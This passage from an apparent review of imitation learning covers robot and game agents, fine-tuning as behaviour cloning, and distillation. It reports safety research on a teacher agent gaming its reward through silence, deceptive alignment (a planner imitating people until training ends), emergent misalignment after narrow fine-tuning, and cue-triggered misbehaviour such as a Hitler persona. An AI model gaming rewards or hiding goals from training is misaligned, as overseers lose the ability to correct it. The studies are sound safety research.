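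Another experiment tested for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. An agent built on it played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and the agent could fit many of these empty exchanges into one conversation. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used little. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

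A behaviour that uses up 10 nats can have a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. Another language model rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

The experiment shows that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding policies are generally simple. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, though Cohen, Bengio and colleagues reply that more careful learners may come to resemble it more closely.

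Their remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, this imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would, so any KL budget restricts the agent at least as tightly as it would if measured against the person. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

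A commenter discussing the paper on LessWrong compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which a small change fools a classifier. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the agent's behaviour looks normal. A teacher who says nothing for a whole lesson would stand out in a summary even if each silence looked unremarkable.

### The limits and faults of the demonstrator

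Another commenter in that discussion objected that the plan fails when someone wants an AI to do something they cannot do themselves, such as cure malaria, because they cannot demonstrate it. A third participant replied that if we can extend a reward to new situations, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour too. The answer was that rewards extend further, because we can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps towards it look nothing like what we would have done.

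*What is narrow value learning?* similarly compares imitation with learning from people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. An agent that only imitates cannot outperform its supervisor, but one that learns from judgements can, because people can often judge performance they could not achieve themselves.

Christiano's answer is to use a person working with AI assistants as the demonstrator, since they can do more together than the person can alone. A new system can learn to imitate the person and assistants together, then assist the person in the next round. He suspects that this could take imitation far beyond human ability, but calls it a big open question. The safety argument also becomes less direct with each round, because the system is no longer copying an unaided person whom others know and trust.

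Imitation also copies faults. Christiano notes that Abbeel and Ng's method reproduces every quirk of the demonstrator that its features can measure. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues require only that the demonstrator can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes the designer is worried about. This standard is much easier to meet than good judgement in general, but running many copies makes it harder. If a person makes a certain serious mistake on one working day in a thousand, 10,000 accurate copies will make it about ten times a day.

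### Could an imitator have goals of its own?

People plan, so a model that imitates them well probably has to represent planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that the model might learn a slightly wrong version of a person's planning. A person might plan only a few years ahead or stop once a result is good enough, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. It could then seek power in ways the person never would. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, since the errors might be harmless and designers might be able to exclude planners of this kind.

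Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would be evidence against such a planner. People leave tasks half finished and settle for adequate results, which a tireless optimiser would not do, so a capable learner should notice the difference. This argument is persuasive for a fully trained imitator that has seen plenty of ordinary behaviour, but less so for a neural network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns how people limit their plans.

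A planner that wanted to survive training could also hide the difference. In the deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, part of the network has its own goal and understands that training will change it if it predicts badly. It therefore imitates people until training ends, then pursues its goal.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, a planner inside the network needs to understand only the computation that produces the next prediction, so it has no obvious reason to form beliefs about a world that continues after training. Second, the planner would be redundant, because another part of the network must already work out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve that answer every time. Since this takes no planning, further training should replace the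 planner with something simpler or put its capacity to better use.

They concede that the second argument is not conclusive. It depends on how training changes networks in practice, and on the planner being separate from the part that predicts people. If the same part of the network did both jobs, training could not remove one ability without damaging the other.

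## Robots and game agents trained on large sets of demonstrations

Many of the failures described so far came from small or uniform sets of recordings, such as ALVINN's two miles of grassy highway. Developers now train robots and game agents on thousands of hours of demonstrations by many people. These demonstrations cover far more situations and more ways of acting in them, but they may still not show which of those ways somebody wants the agent to act.

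### A beautiful waterfall

The MineRL BASALT competitions used tasks in the video game Minecraft for which it is hard to write a reward function. In 2021, teams received only a short written description of each task and 40 to 80 human demonstrations of it, some of them unsuccessful, though they could collect up to ten hours of further human feedback. *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022) reproduces the official descriptions. One task was to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then take a scenic picture of it. Another was to build a pen containing two animals of the same kind next to a village house.

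People judged the results. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers of the 2022 competition turned these judgements into a ranking with TrueSkill, a system that estimates players' strength from who beats whom.

The organisers also supplied a policy trained by behaviour cloning. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), it learned to walk up to existing waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but rarely made one. The likely reason is that players place water only once or twice in a recording. At 20 actions a second, a five-minute recording contains 6,000 actions, so a policy that never places water can predict 99.98% of them correctly. More recordings would add examples of placing water, but their share of the training loss would stay just as small.

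Vinicius Goecks and co-authors won the 2021 competition with a partly hand-written system. It learned to move around by imitating people and used an image classifier trained on extra human labels, but a program the team wrote by hand decided which step came next. The top entry in 2022 also combined learned and scripted parts, and human players still ranked above every entry.

### Three routes, one of them wanted

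Between the two competitions, OpenAI released VPT, a network trained to imitate 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network on 9,875 hours of people playing Bleeding Edge, an online team game. Each match starts on a small island with three jumppads, which launch players to different parts of the main island. People use all three, depending on where their opponents are, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one.

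They trained it in three stages.

1. The network learned to predict players' controller inputs from the images on screen. In 1,000 test runs it reached a jumppad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, as people do.
2. They fine-tuned it on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each jumppad. It now reached a jumppad in 89% of runs, and its choices were spread more evenly.
3. They compared pairs of the agent's own runs, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to increase the agent's reward.

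The reward model gives each run a score r, and training fits the scores to the comparisons by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A run that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win 88% of comparisons between them. When the reward model reused what the imitation network had learned about the game's images, it predicted more than 90% of new comparisons correctly after training on about 100.

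After about a day of play, the agent consistently went to the left jumppad. When it was trained to go right instead, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Players start a match at one of four points, and the fine-tuned agent almost never reached the right jumppad from the two points on the right, so reinforcement learning had almost no successful runs from there to reward. Cloning the highest-scoring fifth of the agent's runs, then applying reinforcement learning, solved the problem.

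More hours of ordinary play would have helped the agent reproduce the players' mixture of routes, but it could not have learned from them which route the designer wanted. It could have learned this from more demonstrations if they had all shown the left jumppad. Jelley and colleagues are interested in cases where a designer can recognise a style but cannot collect enough clean examples of it. Their test was easier than those cases because a simple rule generated the comparisons, whereas real judges would sometimes disagree with one another or contradict themselves.

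### Committing to several actions at once

Large robot systems also begin with imitation. A person usually controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts from a network already trained on images and text, then learns to predict the movements from the images and a written instruction.

Nearly all of these systems use action chunking. The policy predicts the next *k* actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. At 50 actions a second, a robot that carries out a full chunk of 25 acts for half a second without using a new observation. Robots usually succeed more often with chunking, although one would expect it to make them worse at correcting their mistakes.

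In 2025, Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation for why chunking works. They proved that it can keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition because a low-level controller steadies the arm around each commanded position.

Suppose that deviations from the intended path shrink by 10% a step on their own, but the learned policy overreacts to its observations and adds back 20% of the deviation each time it reacts. If it reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 10% a step. If it reacts only at the start of each 20-step chunk, the deviation grows by 10% once and then shrinks for 19 steps, to about 15% of its original size.

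Two studies from August 2026 tested this and other explanations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking worked because it commits to a sequence of actions, the delayed policy should do worse, since it never commits to one.

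The table shows success rates on some of their simulated tasks. The "random delay" policy picks a new delay at every step.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

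On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay worked about as well as chunking or better, partly because people pause. In one task, the person reached for a drawer handle, stopped and then pulled. Suppose the camera shows the same view for ten steps, and the person pulls on the tenth. A policy given only the current view has no record of how long it has waited, so it learns to pull with probability 0.1 at each step. It will pull within three steps 27% of the time, perhaps before the grip is secure, and 4% of the time it will still be waiting after 30 steps. A delayed policy's input still shows the arm approaching the handle, which indicates when to pull.

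Older observations also contain less accumulated error. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in smooth and predictable systems, a delay limits compounding error as effectively as chunking does. But on Tool Hang, a fixed delay performed much worse than chunking. They argue that a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments, which gives it some of the accuracy of averaging several predictors. The random-delay policy, which uses the same predictions without committing to a sequence, closed most of the gap.

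In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied the demonstrator instead. Policies trained on people's demonstrations of four simulated tasks did best when they carried out several actions between observations. When the demonstrators' choices depended only on what the policy could observe, the policies did best with a new observation after every action. In a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and other habits hidden from the policy to a program's demonstrations made it useful again to carry out longer sequences of actions between observations.

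Giving the policy a longer memory, by contrast, raised success and favoured shorter action sequences. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies that saw the last 12 to 20 images and carried out at most three actions before looking again succeeded up to 93.2% of the time. The best policy with only two images carried out six actions before looking again and succeeded 90.6% of the time. Longer memory had the same effects on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a tight bag.

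Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped even when the demonstrator had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues saw the same benefit with 100 demonstrations, but not with 200 or more. Chunking therefore seems to limit compounding error mainly when data is scarce, and to make up for missing memory when data is plentiful. Lazzati and colleagues note that policies with long memories usually perform poorly on small datasets, which may be why most robots still rely on chunking.

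Chunking helps a robot copy a pause of the right length. But the recording does not show whether the person was checking the grip or just reacting slowly, and a robot that copies every pause will be as slow as the person who demonstrated the task.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a company that aims to build one model to control any robot, tried to train a system called π∗0.6 to outperform its human teachers. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *π∗0.6*.

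1. The company starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. A value network learns to estimate how many more steps each task will take, and the policy learns to predict the demonstrators' actions.
2. The policy trains further on demonstrations of one target task.
3. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
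4. Both networks train on all the data for the task so far, starting again from their pretrained versions. Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat.

The value network's estimates make it possible to judge individual actions. Let V be minus the expected number of remaining steps, with a large extra penalty for failure. The advantage of an action measures how much better things go than expected over the next N steps:

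A = V(after N steps) − V(now) − N

If the network predicts 600 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 500, the advantage is −500 + 600 − 50 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the shirt instead slips during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 700, the advantage is −700 + 600 − 50 = −150.

During training, the policy receives a text label with each action, "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is deployed, the policy always receives the positive label. Training is still a form of imitation, but the labels let the policy also learn from poor attempts without repeating them.

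Suppose 20% of the recorded actions in some situation are regrips of the shirt and 80% are pulls, and 90% of the regrips but only 30% of the pulls earn a positive label. Given the positive label, the policy will regrip with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. Another round of attempts can raise this further. But if nobody had ever regripped the shirt, the probability would stay at zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot discovers new methods only through the randomness of its policy and human corrections.

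Corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the expert acts well. They show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, as in DAgger. Amin and colleagues did not expect corrections to make the robot fast, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts take over inconsistently. The robot has to get faster mainly through its own attempts, since it loses one point for every step.

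The tests involved folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. On the espresso task and the hardest laundry task, training on attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made coffee for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The success rate was above 90% on most tasks, but not on the hardest laundry task.

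Each attempt has a time limit, so these figures reflect both speed and reliability. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. The T-shirt task gives clearer evidence about speed. After one round of 300 attempts, the robot already folded more than 90% of T-shirts and shorts, and a second round mainly made it faster. Successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds without any corrections.

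Another experiment used a single orange T-shirt. The policy trained only on demonstrations often folded it wrongly from a certain starting position, for example with the collar facing down. The researchers counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections. The policy had learned from the success labels a requirement that it had not reliably learned from demonstrations.

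Those labels need a clear standard. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot may make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so somebody has to decide how to check whether it is clean.

Other developers have started to use the same method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid shop robots that run on GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia. GR00T has separate parts for understanding the scene and producing movements, so the developers put the advantage label in the written instruction. They also treat every human correction as positive.

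### Labelling how each task was done

π∗0.6 needed separate training for each target task. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster form of reinforcement learning that needs only a few hours of data for precise tasks. Its next general model, π0.7, followed in April and handles all the tasks with a single network. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on a mixture of good demonstrations, poor ones, failures, videos of people and earlier robots' attempts. They warn that simply combining such data would make the model average different ways of doing a task.

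They therefore gave the policy extra inputs for each recording: its length (rounded to the nearest 500 steps), a quality score from 1 to 5, and labels marking stretches where the robot made a mistake. People supply the scores and labels. When running the robot, the operator can ask for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. The policy thus learns what slow work looks like from slow recordings, but doesn't slow down when someone asks for speed.

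Some requirements, such as exactly how a neatly folded T-shirt should look, are hard to put into words or scores. π0.7 can therefore also receive a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. A separate image model generates the picture from the current view and the instruction.

According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a single model matched the separately trained versions of π∗0.6 on laundry, espresso and box tasks, and was sometimes faster. Its training data included attempts by those earlier versions, so its speed did not come from imitating people alone. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings, succeeding about as often as experienced teleoperators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

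The company also asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company had collected no demonstrations of. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings involving air fryers, along with some from a public dataset. With a single instruction, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, because it already had most of the movements it needed and the coaching supplied their order. After several sessions, the company used the person's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

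Companies are still trying different routes to general-purpose robots. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model from Google DeepMind. The same week, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots.

For specific jobs, developers still collect demonstrations in response to failures. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence, which makes π0.7, let outside companies train its latest models on their own recordings. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual process as collecting demonstrations, training, testing the robot, and using its failures to decide what to record next. The failures included a garment that was inside out and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. This process corrects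 only what the testers count as a failure, so a robot that folds shirts with the collar down will keep doing so unless a test requires the collar to face up.

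## Language models fine-tuned on written demonstrations

Chatbots also learn from demonstrations. After pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, its developer usually trains it further on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning, and *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) points out that it is behaviour cloning.

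### Text as a sequence of actions

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". A demonstration is a complete answer. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

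L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning uses the same log loss as the driving examples. The loss is usually summed over only the answer, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

Language models differ from robots most in their dynamics. A robot's action can fail, as when a wet mug slips out of its gripper, but a chosen token is always added to the end of the text. A developer can therefore let a model write as many answers as the budget allows, without a simulator or any risk of damage. Tokens are also discrete, so a model can match the demonstrator's choice exactly, which isn't possible with a continuous quantity such as a steering angle.

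Errors can still build up, because the model continues from what it has already written. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The demonstrator may also have information that the model lacks. If the demonstrator looks up a date, the written answer doesn't show the lookup, and a model that copies such answers may come to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned them.

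The dynamics are more complicated when a model works as an agent. *USA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes a run as text from the model alternating with observations from its environment, such as search results. The loss excludes these observations because the model must respond to them but can't choose them.

### The same code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary help with Python code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

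Their main test used eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". Another language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

Two control datasets used similar requests. One had answers with secure code. The other had the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and co-authors suggested that the teaching request explains the code without implying bad intentions.

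We can illustrate this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model initially assigns a 98% probability that the writer of its answers is a helpful expert, 1% that it is a careless programmer and 1% that it is a malicious one. The expert puts an undisclosed flaw in 1% of answers, and each of the other two does so in 50%. After two flawed answers, the probability that the writer is the expert falls to about 2%, and the probabilities of the careless and malicious writers rise to about 49% each. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three writers would have supplied it, so the probabilities would not have changed.

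More examples of insecure code would never distinguish the careless writer from the malicious one, because in this example both write it equally often. The two writers would behave very differently if someone asked how to make money quickly. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the same ambiguity arises. Flawed code is consistent with a writer who wants to do harm, a writer who is bad at security, and a rule that applies only to Python. The model's behavior on other tasks depends on which of these its earlier training makes easiest to learn.

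### Where the malicious character comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other subject areas. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the areas caused misalignment. When a user needed money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting cash. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

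They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

One feature had an especially strong effect. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that pre-training teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Making the model more like a nasty character reduces the loss, because it raises the probability of the bad advice in the training data, but it also gives the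 model the character's other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

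Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar account in *The persona selection model*. When training rewards an assistant for cheating on coding tasks, the model also learns what sort of person would cheat. Anthropic found that such training made Claude express a desire for world domination, and that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this. It compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

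Experiments that strengthen or weaken features give causal evidence that those features contribute to bad behaviour, but they do not establish that fine-tuning always works through a character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on answers that were not malicious but expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Odd tastes may be associated with unpleasant characters in the pre-training text, but a general shift away from the usual assistant could also explain the result.

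The starting model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried several learning schedules to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

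### Inoculation prompting

If a model infers an unstated reason for the demonstrated behaviour, a developer can try stating a better one in the training data. In a method they called inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it after training. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes, although the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

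The instruction has to explain the behaviour. A longer instruction containing the statement "the code you write often has a subtle error of some sort" worked. A placebo of similar form, containing only the statement that users often ask for code, did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction that makes the flawed code less surprising leaves less prediction error for training to correct, so the model's general behaviour changes less. On this view, the teaching request in the original control was a form of inoculation.

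A further experiment supports their explanation. They taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples reduced how much Spanish the model learned to use by default, about as much as an instruction that mentioned Spanish directly. Adding "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the use of capitals.

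Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high scores. A model trained to predict the scores did badly when the pattern reversed. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the model no longer had to learn the pattern as a general rule.

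Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tests. But small changes in wording mattered. In a model trained on conversations where the user's mathematics was always right, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did much more to prevent flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often fail to draw out harmful behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses them.

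A developer also has to know what is wrong with the data before stating a reason for it. Only someone who had noticed the pattern in the restaurant reviews could have written the instruction that prevented it.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

A model trained with inoculation may still learn to misbehave whenever the reason given in training seems to apply. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 was misaligned almost 0% of the time on the standard questions, but 7.1% of the time when the same questions were put inside a request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so the original finding for that model largely stands.

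The cues that trigger a trained behaviour can be hard to predict. One dataset mixed about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After training on it without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the distinctive format of those 90 questions. The researchers then inoculated it by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested with no instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. They sometimes did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

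Mixing in good examples can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip. The recipes fit both "poison fish dishes" and "be malicious when the sea comes up" equally well, and the model partly learned the second.

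Inoculation can still be useful. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning under production conditions, and the company has started using it to train Claude. In that kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features help. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the training instruction later triggered misalignment in 21.6% of answers if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

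### How often it happens and how easily it reverses

Emergent misalignment varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their measure is

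Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives a Δ of 0.4, because the rate has moved 40% of the way to its maximum. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Δ stayed near zero for models trained on good answers to the same prompts.

The results at both extremes are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method adjusted only part of the model. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

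Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but raised the measure for discrimination by 0.18. Wang and colleagues had also found that code caused less misalignment than bad advice. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how other models will behave, and a model that scores zero on the eight questions may still have changed.

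Early results suggested that the effect was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such quick recoveries. The researchers trained one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice did cause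 misalignment. The experiment shows that an effect of answer length can look like a change in a model's character, though it does not refute Wang and colleagues' result, because it used a different model.

Some misalignment remains after longer retraining too. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was near zero. When the model was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. That is still low, but a tester who didn't know the model had been trained on insecure code would have no reason to try that format.

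### Inferring a reward from written answers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might seem able to do better, since it is meant to infer what the answers achieve instead of copying their words. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish it from the more common way of learning a reward for a language model, in which people compare pairs of answers, because IRL needs only the demonstrations. Knowing the dynamics helps because the learner can generate its own answers and compare them with the demonstrated ones.

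*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, like other behaviour cloning, is already equivalent to a form of IRL. The reason is easiest to see with the maximum-entropy model, which gives an answer with total reward R a log-probability of R − log Z. Let V(s) be the log of the sum of exp(remaining reward) over every way of finishing the text *s*. Then the log-probability of choosing token *a* is

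log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text with *a* added. When we add this up over a whole answer, the V terms cancel except at the two ends. V is 0 for a finished answer and log Z for the bare prompt, which leaves R − log Z. Making the recorded tokens as probable as possible is therefore the same as making the recorded answers as probable as possible under maximum-entropy IRL.

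The V terms are potential shaping with γ = 1, so log π(a | s) can serve as a reward for each token. This reward only restates the policy, as with the commuters' choice of road. For example, a reward extracted from a model trained on insecure code would favour whatever that model already tends to write, including its advice about money.

The reward implied by a fine-tuned model's token probabilities can still be useful for further training, because it gives every token a score, not just the whole answer. *Beyond Imitation* uses reinforcement learning to maximise each token's reward relative to a baseline. If the baseline is the model before fine-tuning, a token whose probability fine-tuning raised from 0.1 to 0.6 gets a reward of ln 6, or about 1.8. A token whose probability has not changed gets 0.

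In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) add a term to the usual fine-tuning loss. The term depends on the difference between the value of choosing a token and the value of the resulting text, which links decisions across the whole answer. They report better performance and more varied answers than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the method is more complicated.

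IRL can do better than the demonstrators when it makes stronger assumptions about them, as Kim and colleagues did with their small language model. But their method had to be given limits on how far each demonstrator fell short, and ordinary collections of example answers don't include these.

### Letting a teacher mark the student's own text

Developers often train a small language model to copy a larger one, which is called distillation. In the simplest version, the larger model (the teacher) writes answers and the smaller one (the student) is trained to reproduce them. As *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) points out, a student trained this way learns from a fixed collection of text, but when it is used it has to continue text it wrote itself.

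On-policy distillation deals with this much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. *USA* states the loss as

L(θ) = E[Σ (log π_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

where the average covers answers that the student writes. If the student chose a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.05, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. If the teacher gives 0.8, the token subtracts 0.47. Some versions use the teacher's probabilities for many or all possible tokens, which provides more information than the single correct action that DAgger asks for.

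The teacher is a program, so nobody has to label the student's text by hand, and a bad answer from a half-trained student does no harm. But the method requires the teacher to give sensible guidance on text it would never have written. If the student makes an early mistake in a proof, the teacher's most probable next token may continue the mistake rather than correct it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats the reliability of this guidance as a central question for the field.

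Even perfect distillation reproduces only the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher gives bad financial advice, the student learns to give it in more situations than a fixed set of answers would have covered.

### What developers use demonstrations for

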